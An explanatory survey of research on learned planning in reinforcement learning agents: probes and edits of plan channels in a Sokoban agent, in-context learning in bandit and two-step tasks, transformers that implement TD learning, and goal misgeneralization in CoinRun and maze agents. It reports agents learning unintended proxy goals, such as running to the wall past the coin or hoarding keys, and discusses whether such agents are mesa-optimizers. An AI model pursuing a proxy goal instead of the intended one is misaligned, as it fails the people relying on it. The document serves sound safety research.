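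The agents relied on those estimates to different degrees. Guez and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.97. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used the same value for the DRC agent they trained in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used 0.5 in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the target for the first move in a stretch includes rewards from an average of two moves before it uses an estimate, compared with about 15 moves when $\lambda$ is 0.97. All three groups used a discount of 0.97.

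### Better play with more time

Extra computing time can help an agent that searches, but it shouldn't change the moves of an agent that follows a stored policy. Guez and colleagues tested this by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. For a network with memory laid out like the board, the share solved rose by about 5% on levels harder than those it had trained on. A network with ordinary memory did not improve.

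The extra steps seem to prevent hasty pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that their agent solved only with six extra steps. Without them, it put the first box on a target about four moves earlier, collecting a quick reward but often blocking the rest of the level.

Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels around this mistake. The agent starts near a box that it can push straight onto a target, but the target is at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and its target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an easy reward but blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels when it moved immediately, and most of them when it had extra steps before moving.

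The agent also takes extra time on its own. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which reduces its reward and leaves the puzzle unchanged. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. When they made the agent stand still for the first six steps, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves it had originally made after the cycle, for 30 steps or more.

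To check that pacing benefited the agent, the researchers retrained it with the option to stand still and varied the penalty for doing so. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still, while the total time it spent pacing or standing stayed about the same. Training therefore seems to have favored delays that gained more reward than they lost. A two-step circle lost the agent 0.2, while a wrong push could lose it the reward of 10 for finishing.

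The network may not detect when it needs more time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether the agent was in a cycle, and the probe did poorly. The agent may keep moving around until its plan for some box is strong enough to trigger a push.

The benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learned better heuristics for medium levels, including when to delay. If so, further training replaced some decision-time computation, but only on the medium levels.

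### Reading the plan

Better play with more time is only indirect evidence of planning, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans in the network's memory. They guessed that the network might store a plan as a map that records, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it.

They trained linear probes to predict these directions from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a single square. In the second layer, the probe for box directions had an average F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means no missed pushes and no false alarms. The same kind of probe scored 0.25 when its input was the square's contents on the board instead. The agent does not seem to store its plan as a list of moves, because probes for "the action in three steps," "the action in four steps" and so on did only slightly better than probes given just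 the board.

Over a whole board, the directions usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the plan after each tick. The plans matched the agent's later moves increasingly closely. In individual levels, they saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Sometimes the network replaced a route that ran into an obstacle with a longer one, or assigned a box to a different target.

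They describe this as the agent evaluating its plans, but the evidence at this stage was a set of examples. The network can also change a route by correcting a rough first guess, without comparing it to anything.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar maps in their own agent and linked them to pacing. The plan was worse at the start of a cycle, with an F1 score of 51%, than at the same point in levels where the agent did not pace, where the score was 68%. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them.

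### Changing the plan

To find out whether the agent acts on these maps, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built levels with a short route and a longer one, where the agent would normally take the short route. In one set the choice was about the agent's own path, and in the other it was about the route for a box. For each direction, and for "never," the probe had learned a vector of 32 numbers. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares along the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long route began. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size:

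| Layer edited | Agent's path, learned vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, learned vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits changed the rest of the plan as well as the next move, and the agent still finished the level. The results for random vectors on the agent's path varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points in the last layer, so the box test in that layer is the most convincing comparison. The researchers made the 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs.

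Similar edits also worked in the corridor levels, where they could substitute for extra time. Marking a step into the corridor, or a push that moved the first box out of the way, could lead the agent to solve levels it otherwise failed.

The agent was harder to redirect on ordinary hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues managed to change the direction of its next push in 49.3% of attempts. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any alternative direction worked without obviously trapping the box. The agent also tended to return to a better plan once they stopped editing, so some mechanism in the network counteracted bad plans, although these experiments didn't identify it.

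Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with clearer plans in their memory gained more from extra time, as we would expect if the network uses the plans to benefit from that time. But many abilities improve together early in training, so the editing experiments are stronger evidence.

### How the network builds a path

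In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the agent from the 2024 paper and worked out much of its algorithm from the weights. The agent's memory contains 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers identified 59 as path channels, which store planned movements. In a channel for pushing boxes down, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go down.

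Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. When the researchers stopped the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

The network builds a route in four ways:

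1. It places short path segments next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend each segment by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a route tends to turn only when something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The same kernels pass these numbers back along the route, which erases it and lets an alternative grow.
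4. Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is left.

The third process is a form of backtracking. In one large level, the network extended a route from the target into a dead end, erased the last part of it and found the correct turn. When the researchers changed the negative numbers at the wall to positive ones, the network kept the route and extended it through the wall. They repeated this test on steps from 512 levels in which part of a plan was fading next to a negative square. The change stopped the fading 85.1% of the time in the channels for distant moves, but only 48.9% of the time in the channels for the next few moves, possibly because negative numbers also have other functions there.

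The researchers tested the fourth process in a level with two equally good routes for a box. Normally, the route with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other within a couple of steps. After they removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

All this looks much like the sweeps in the four-by-four maze, but here training produced weights that carry out something like those sweeps on each new board. Every Sokoban level has a new arrangement of walls, boxes and targets, and the agent carries over its method of finding a route.

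The kernels also contain part of a model of the game, since they encode which square a move leads to and that walls block moves. Nobody trained the network to predict the next board, so it must have learned these rules because they helped it choose moves and estimate values.

The algorithm also works on some boards larger than those the agent trained on. With a small replacement for its final part, the 2024 agent solved some levels with three to four times the usual area. It failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because the numbers in the path channels faded over long distances. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. A collection of memorized patterns would be unlikely to improve this way. They also found path channels, extension kernels and suppression between directions in four other networks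 trained from different random weights. In the main network, the suppression was in place after 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training.

### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. In their ICLR 2026 slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer."

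The 2024 paper, which has several of the same authors, had instead concluded with low confidence that the agent did not search. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They found no plans active at the same time, and no place where the network stored a value for each plan. The number of extra steps a level needed also didn't track how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it.

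The later paper removes the first of these objections. The network does hold competing routes at the same time, and the researchers found the connections that select between them. T82 lacks this kind of evidence. The search is still narrow. The routes compete on individual squares, between directions for a box, and the researchers can't yet explain how the network selects which box to work on next. Sometimes a small change that should make no difference, such as moving the agent by one square, changes its plan. In one simple level, the agent tries endlessly to push two boxes onto the same target.

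Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues propose the numbers in the path channels as this objective. These numbers work somewhat like Q-values, since each is attached to a square and a direction, targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the highest one is selected.

But the numbers don't measure the agent's expected reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 in training, so a long route should have a lower value than a short one, but the path channels don't represent length. The network usually picks short routes because it completes them first. To show this, the researchers started the network with two partly completed routes to the same target, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had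 two, it chose the shorter one.

The critic's estimate doesn't seem to choose the plan either, even though training adjusts it to predict reward. In the 2024 study, a probe could read the estimate almost perfectly from the memory as a whole, but the researchers found no pattern of separate values for separate plans. They think the critic probably counts the squares on the planned paths. If so, the network makes the plan first and computes its value from it, and the backups helped to train the search without supplying the objective it uses.

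The goal is spread over several parts of the network. Some channels mark where the targets are, and the kernels extend routes from those marks until they meet the routes from the boxes. The network's objective could be described as "connect each box to a target," but no part of the network is known to score a complete plan. The conclusion of the slides is less cautious on this point than their earlier wording, which is that the researchers can identify "sort of a value function." The slides also define a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer, without requiring the goal to be explicitly represented.

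The network is therefore a mesa-optimizer on this looser definition and a borderline case on the original one. Counting it as one does not require counting every policy as an optimizer, because the network represents possible routes internally, develops them over several ticks, and keeps or drops a route partly because of what lies further along it. But a route's strength is partly a record of how the search is going, which makes it hard to separate the objective from the procedure. One test for a separable goal would be to write a target into the target channels where the board has none. If the agent then planned a route and pushed a box there, the contents of those channels would be functioning as an objective.

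The mismatch over path length is a small but real example of a network learning an unintended goal. Training rewarded short solutions, but the network learned to favor whichever route connects first. On normal boards that is nearly always the shorter route too, so the researchers had to write an artificial starting state into the network's memory to separate the two preferences. They consider the difference benign.

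### What may have favored planning

The agent had a recurrent network and trained on many different levels with a common structure. Hubinger and colleagues expected these conditions, among others, to encourage internal search. The experiments give some idea of how much each of the three mattered.

A network can form a plan without memory. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network that had none, and a probe could read its future box movements almost as well as in DRC, with an F1 score of 84.5%. The plan formed over the early and middle layers of a single pass. But this network had to start again at every move, so it couldn't improve a plan by waiting, and it solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC. An agent also doesn't need to repeat its layers within a move to perform well. Guez and colleagues found that nine different layers, each run once per move, did as well in the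 end as three layers run three times, and slightly better when both trained on medium levels.

The layout of the memory probably mattered more. What happens on a square in Sokoban depends mostly on the squares next to it, and each DRC layer passes information between neighboring squares. A single small kernel can therefore extend a route by one square anywhere on the board. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid with an ordinary list of numbers, the network solved only 74% of levels. Nobody programmed a search into DRC, but its design made this one easy to learn. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second game, Mini PacMan, but that game is also played on a grid. They say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

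The number of training levels affected how well the agents generalized. With 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, the gap in performance between training levels and new ones was 6.5 percentage points for the standard DRC and 33.5 for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. With 1,000, the agents did worse even on the levels they trained on, perhaps because they had too few easy ones to start from. Guez and colleagues didn't look inside these networks, so the results don't show whether a narrower set of levels would have produced stored routes instead of planning.

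The effect of bootstrapping is the least certain. Agents learned to plan with $\lambda$ at 0.97 and at 0.5, so planning does not seem to depend on one particular setting. But the two groups also used different step penalties, training lengths and ways of representing the board, so their results can't be compared directly. None of these studies varied the strength of value learning alone. Guez and colleagues trained the same networks to imitate an expert, which involves no value learning, but they measured only how well the networks predicted the expert's moves. If those networks also turned out to contain path channels, the levels and the network's design would explain the planning better than the backups do.

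## Recurrent agents that learn within an episode while their weights are fixed

The Sokoban agent can see the whole board before it moves. In other tasks the agent has to discover important facts, such as which of two slot machines pays better, while it is acting. Recurrent networks trained on many such tasks can improve during an episode even though their weights are fixed, so whatever they learn must be in their activations.

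In 2020, the online post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* described these results to AI safety researchers. A reinforcement learning algorithm already tracks values and passes them from state to state, so Abram Demski asked why training would build a second such algorithm inside the network instead of just making the values accurate.

### Bandits with frozen weights

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind (2016) used bandit problems. In each episode, the agent had 100 pulls to divide between two arms. Each arm paid 1 with its own probability and 0 otherwise. The researchers drew new probabilities for every episode and kept them fixed within it.

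The agent was a recurrent network with 48 memory units. Its inputs were its last action, the reward that followed and the number of the current pull. Wang and colleagues trained it with an actor-critic method, without giving it a model of the task. After 20,000 episodes they set the learning rate to zero and tested it on new bandits.

With frozen weights, the agent lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, but more than Gittins indices, which Wang and colleagues treat as the optimum. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations. When the researchers withheld the reward input, performance fell to chance. Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) independently found much the same thing in *RL²*, and their agents also came close to hand-designed algorithms.

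The agents learned methods that suited the bandits they had trained on. In one set of bandits, the two arms' probabilities always summed to 1, so a loss on one arm was evidence for the other. Agents trained on these bandits performed about as well as Gittins indices, but they did worse than before on bandits with unrelated arms.

Another bandit had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. One arm paid 5 and nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm paid 5. The agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then the arm that paid 5 for the remaining four pulls, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the other ten arms until one pays 5, then staying with it, earns 11 on average.

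In a third variant, the probabilities changed during the episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. A simple learner keeps a value $V$ for each arm and updates it by $V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$, which is Q-learning without a next state. The agent did better than this rule did with the rule's best fixed step size, $\alpha = 0.5$. Wang and colleagues fitted the rule to the agent's choices and found a higher step size in the episodes with fast changes. The fit was imperfect, so the agent was probably not using exactly this rule.

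### What accurate values require

Part of the answer to Demski's question is that accurate values for a bandit depend on what has happened in the episode. Averaged over all episodes, each arm pays half the time. A Q-table with no memory would correctly give both arms a value of 0.5, which is no help in choosing between them. If an arm's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then after $w$ wins in $n$ pulls its chance of paying next time is

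$$\frac{w+1}{n+2}$$

A bandit arm that has paid three times out of three has a value of 0.8 for the next pull. A network that estimates such values accurately will appear to be learning.

Backups can compute the best way to respond to these histories before any episode begins. Take an episode with just two pulls. If the first pull wins, the agent should repeat it, for an expected 2/3. If it loses, the agent should switch to the untried arm, for an expected 1/2. The value of the start is therefore

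$$\tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac23\right) + \tfrac12\left(0 + \tfrac12\right) \approx 1.08$$

compared with 1 for an agent that ignores the first result. This is an ordinary Bellman backup, in which the state includes the results so far.

With 100 pulls there are about 4 × 10⁵⁹ possible histories before the last pull, but the agent only needs the number of wins and losses on each arm, which leaves about 4.4 million combinations. A network of this size has roughly 10,000 weights, so it can't store a separate response to each combination and must have learned a more compact rule.

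### Three answers to Demski

Demski suggested two reasons for a second learning algorithm. If rewards are rare, an inner algorithm could give itself faster feedback. Alternatively, the outer algorithm might learn too slowly, or at a rate that doesn't suit the situation, and an inner one could adjust the rate. Rare rewards can't explain the bandit results, because those agents saw an outcome after every pull. The second reason fits the bandits with changing probabilities, where the agent adjusted how fast it learned.

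Hubinger proposed a third reason. Training can use the outcome of an action only after the agent has taken it, so if acting well requires learning, the network has to do that learning itself. This fits the experiments well. In the bandit tasks, training processed each episode as a single block, so the weights changed only after the last pull, too late to help with that bandit.

In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, objected that a training algorithm can also update the weights after every step. Mikulik expected a recurrent agent trained that way to learn within episodes too. In Mikulik's view, gradient updates are a poor way to keep track of facts about the current episode. The agent needs to add one to a count of wins, and a small step in weight space may not do anything that simple. The network can change its activations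 in any way it has learned to.

Mikulik's explanation seems more general, although the two are compatible. Fast weight updates would also have to be undone for each new bandit, while activations can be reset without any learning. But Wang and colleagues didn't compare their agents with a network whose weights changed after every pull, so the experiments don't show how large the advantage is.

### The two-step task

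The bandit agents learned to learn, but they didn't need to plan, because pulling an arm didn't change what they could do next. Wang and colleagues therefore also used the two-step task, which neuroscientists had designed to distinguish model-free from model-based choice. A model-free learner stores the values of actions, while a model-based learner computes them when it chooses, using a model of where each action leads.

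In Wang and colleagues' version, the agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y with probability 0.25, and action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. The state with the higher reward probability changes at random between episodes, while the transition probabilities stay the same. Each episode has ten trials.

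Suppose the agent takes action 1, lands in Y against the odds, and gets a reward. A model-free learner credits action 1 and repeats it. A model-based learner concludes that Y is probably the good state and switches to action 2, which usually leads there. The two kinds of learner differ only after rare transitions:

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeats | repeats |
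| Common transition, no reward | switches | switches |
| Rare transition, reward | repeats | switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | switches | repeats |

The model-based calculation is a backup made at decision time:

$$Q_{MB}(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\,V(s')$$

After one reward in Y, the expected reward is 0.82 in Y and 0.18 in X. Action 2 is then worth 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66, and action 1 is worth 0.34. People and animals often show a mixture of the two patterns, so researchers fit their choices with $Q = w\,Q_{MB} + (1-w)\,Q_{MF}$, where $Q_{MF}$ is the stored value. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this mixture as a baseline.

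*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) showed by simulation that planning doesn't earn more reward in the original version of the task. Wang and colleagues chose probabilities that make planning more useful. Although a model-free algorithm had trained their agent, its choices followed the model-based pattern when its weights were frozen.

However, a very small table produces the same pattern. The agent only has to remember the last trial and follow four rules: after a reward in X or no reward in Y, take action 1, and after a reward in Y or no reward in X, take action 2. An agent following these rules identifies the good state 90% of the time and earns 0.66 per trial after the first, compared with 0.70 for an agent that knew the good state from the start. So the agent could come close to the best possible score without predicting where an action leads,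 and ordinary backups could find the four rules during training.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, warned that model-free strategies can look like model-based ones in this task. Wang and colleagues cite the warning and suspect that their network uses such a strategy. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, a later experiment, sometimes reverses the transition probabilities, so that a fixed rule for choosing an action from the location of the last reward stops working. Even this might not show whether a trained network is model-based, because the network could also store responses to the reversals if it had met enough of them in training.

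DeepMind's researchers later proposed that brains learn in a similar way. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) argues that dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex, and that this creates a faster learning algorithm in that network's activity.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the bandit results were unsurprising and called them "extremely basic RL theory" in a comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. When an agent can't see everything relevant, a good policy has to depend on what it has observed so far. A DQN agent playing Pong looks at the ball to decide where to move, and a bandit agent looks at its past rewards to decide which arm to pull. Researchers call the bandit agent's behavior learning only because they usually solve bandits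 with programs known as learning algorithms. Shah saw almost no evidence in these results that networks learn to search.

Shah is right about search. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that an agent could do well by usually repeating whatever had recently earned the most, without considering the consequences of its options. Demski largely agreed, and added to the original post that the experiments provided only a little evidence.

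But Demski still saw a difference of degree between reacting to observations and learning. A weather model might predict more rain after a rainy day. If the patterns it has to predict become varied enough, the best model starts to resemble a general learning algorithm. At the other end of the scale, a network may only recognize which of several familiar tasks it faces. The two-step agent is close to that end, since its task has only two versions. This difference matters for safety because training constrains an agent's behavior less when the agent can learn something really new. Demski was more worried about such a learner, even one that doesn't search, than about a thermostat-like set of heuristics.

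### Temporal-difference learning inside a transformer

It is not possible to tell from behavior alone which algorithm a network has learned. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Jiuqi Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) identified the algorithm for a simpler problem by examining the weights. Their transformer estimates the value of a state under a fixed policy, given that state and a record of states and rewards from an unfamiliar task.

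Temporal-difference learning, or TD, is bootstrapping applied to recorded steps. Suppose that the value estimate is $\beta^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of state $s$ and $\beta$ holds one number per feature. For $n$ recorded steps from $s_i$ to $s'_i$ with reward $r_i$, one round of updates is

$$\beta_{l+1} = \beta_l + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[r_i + \gamma\,\beta_l^\top\phi(s'_i) - \beta_l^\top\phi(s_i)\bigr]\,\phi(s_i)$$

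The researchers proved that one layer of a transformer with linear attention, a simplified form of the usual attention mechanism, can carry out exactly one such round. The layer stores the current value of the bracket next to each recorded step, rather than $\beta$ itself, and the next layer uses all those values to correct the estimates again.

Suppose a record goes from A to B with no reward, and then from B to the end with a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, a separate feature for each state and a full-size step, the first layer gives B a value of 1 and the second gives A a value of 0.9. The values spread backward by one move per layer, as they did with each sweep in the maze, so a transformer of this kind with fifteen layers can carry a reward back fifteen moves.

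The researchers first set the weights of a fifteen-layer transformer by hand. Across 300 random tasks, its error fell as the record got longer, although its weights never changed. They then trained transformers with ordinary TD on many random tasks, rewarding only accurate value estimates. The trained weights consistently implemented TD, even though the same design can also carry out other methods.

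This is the most direct evidence that training can do what puzzled Demski. Training with backups produced a network that makes backups itself, because the values it had to predict differed in every task. The theory of why this happens is incomplete. The proof covers a single layer, and it shows that training will stay among weights of this kind once it reaches them, but not that it will reach them. The network also evaluates a policy that someone else chose and doesn't compare actions, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer.

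### TabQL

*TabQL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to move Q-learning's updates from training to use. Its agent chooses actions with a tabular foundation model, a network trained on millions of synthetic tables to predict a missing entry from the other rows. The model's weights stay frozen. Each row in its context gives a recent state, an action and an estimated Q-value, and the model predicts a Q-value for every action in the current state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. A new experience can affect the next decision once it enters the context.

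The backups in what Liu and colleagues call "in-context Bellman inference" still happen mostly in the training of a DQN agent. This agent supplies the Q-values in the table. It trains alone at first and keeps training by TD after the frozen model takes over. The frozen model's pretraining involved no rewards or backups, and the paper's appendix explains that it works by fitting a smooth function to the noisy estimates it receives. TabQL therefore generalizes when the model is used, but most of the value learning stays in the DQN's weights. The transformer that carries out TD is a better example of backups made at decision time.

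In three small grid worlds, TabQL came close to the best possible score with roughly a tenth of the experience that DQN and two of its variants needed. It also learned to balance a pole on a cart faster than they did. Each decision took more computation, because the model had to process the table as well as the current state. This tradeoff makes sense when experience is hard to collect, as with a real robot, but not in a fast simulator.

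It also depended on good stored values. In a taxi-driving task, switching to the frozen model after 3,000 steps left the agent stuck with a poor policy, while switching after 5,000 steps or more worked reliably. If the DQN's estimates are wrong in a consistent way, the frozen model will reproduce the error.

### Facts that don't exist yet

Training can't store which arm of a new bandit will give more reward, only a way of finding out and responding. The same applies to a navigation experiment that Wang and colleagues recount, in which the layout stayed fixed but the goal moved every episode. A recurrent agent took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time in an episode and about 30 on later visits, while a network without memory didn't improve. The recurrent agent's weights could store the layout, but its activations had to hold the goal's location.

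Solutions to tasks like these are hard to store in advance because the relevant facts don't exist until the episode begins. In the 2019 model of optimization at two levels, their huge number of instances should favor computation at run time. But they require memory, and the computation can be as small as the four rules of the two-step task. Search becomes necessary when both the facts are new and working out what to do about them takes many steps, as on each new Sokoban board. Wang and colleagues expected something similar. They suspected that their own agent was following a habit, and pointed to earlier recurrent networks, trained on random mazes, that had learned to approximate dynamic programming.

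## CoinRun: a wrong goal without demonstrated search

The Sokoban agent makes a new plan for each board, but many trained agents may only reuse what worked in training. They can still do harm if what they stored serves the wrong goal. The best-known example is an agent trained to reach a coin in CoinRun, a simple video game. Nobody has shown that this agent searches, but it ran past the coin when researchers moved it.

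### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters, lava and other obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and there are no other rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. They used an actor-critic method with bootstrapped value estimates and a network without memory.

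In the test levels, the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike those in training. Dying or getting stuck would have been a capability failure instead.

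The agent often touches the coin by accident, because its route to the end can run straight through it. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues ran their trained agent on 50,000 test levels, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random, without using the screen, got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

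*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same result with a different training algorithm, a recurrent network and about 100 million levels. The agent's score hardly changed when the coin was made invisible, so neither memory nor a thousand times as many levels prevented the failure.

### What the policy and the values had learned

Langosco and colleagues tested the agent's actor and critic separately. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no measurable difference.

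They then let the agent run through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall. In the training levels, doing either gets the coin. In new levels, the actor's moves can conflict with the critic's estimates because the actor doesn't use those estimates to choose a move.

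The network may not represent the coin in a usable form. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when its move probabilities indicated uncertainty. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had already missed the coin. They also trained a helper program, on the test levels themselves, to decide when to call the expert. When the helper received the raw image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it received the agent's internal activations instead, it called 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mainly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the activations do not represent the coin. That may be too strong, because the helper might have relied on ledges as an easier signal than a faint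 trace of the coin.

A critic can learn to respond to the object that matters. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, altered what an agent observed and recorded how its critic's estimates changed. In their game, collecting a diamond typically requires a tool such as a pickaxe, and the critic learned to distinguish a diamond the agent could collect from one that was only present. CoinRun's training levels, by contrast, never required the critic to distinguish the coin from the wall.

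### How a value function comes to hold the wrong goal

Training fits a value function to the states that the agent visits. Suppose a simple critic estimates the value of a state from two features, the coin and the end wall:

$$\hat v = w_c\,x_c + w_w\,x_w$$

Just before the agent reaches the coin in training, both features are present and the value is about 10. Let $x_c = 1$ and $x_w = 3$, since the wall takes up more of the screen. Any weights with $w_c + 3w_w = 10$ fit perfectly and so have the same training error, including $w_c = 10$ with no weight on the wall, and $w_w = 10/3$ with no weight on the coin.

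If both weights start at 0, gradient descent changes each in proportion to its feature, so $w_w$ always grows three times as fast as $w_c$. They stop at $w_c = 1$ and $w_w = 3$, so the wall accounts for 9 of the 10 points. Backups then carry this estimate to all the earlier states in the level. Every value is correct as long as the coin is beside the wall. In a test level where the two are apart, the critic values standing next to the coin at 1 and standing next to the wall at 9.

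The real critic is a deep network, so the example illustrates only the ambiguity and one way training might resolve it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal, or proxy, when it is easier to learn than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback.

Backups also assign value to things that used to lead to reward. In another of their experiments, an agent collected keys to open chests, its only source of reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth picking up. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

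### Varying the training levels

In the two-feature example, adding a single training state with the coin away from the wall would determine the weights, because only $w_c = 10$ and $w_w = 0$ fit both states. Real agents in CoinRun also need surprisingly little of this variety. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and their agent then found coins throughout the level.

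Other tasks need more variation in where the goal appears. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was usually, but not always, there. It relied on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large region.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured the threshold in three small maze tasks. In one task, their agents pursued the wrong goal until about 1% of the training levels separated it from the right one. In the other two, the figure was about 10%. They also proved a simple result about why a small share of such levels may not be enough to teach the right goal. If returns run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels separate the two goals, an agent that ignores the right goal loses at most 0.01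 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return can therefore produce that agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible return, instead of training for average performance. A second program, the adversary, selects these levels. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps selecting such levels. They proved that ideal training of this kind prevents goal misgeneralization. In their experiments, the strongest version worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. However, it used exact calculations of the best possible return, which developers rarely have. With estimated returns, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in a task with keys and chests. The method also needs a correct reward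 in the rare levels and a way to generate them.

Retraining may not completely replace an earlier goal either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and color in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. Afterward, each agent faced 276 pairs of objects. Using one score per object, the researchers correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations where training had never rewarded any particular choice.

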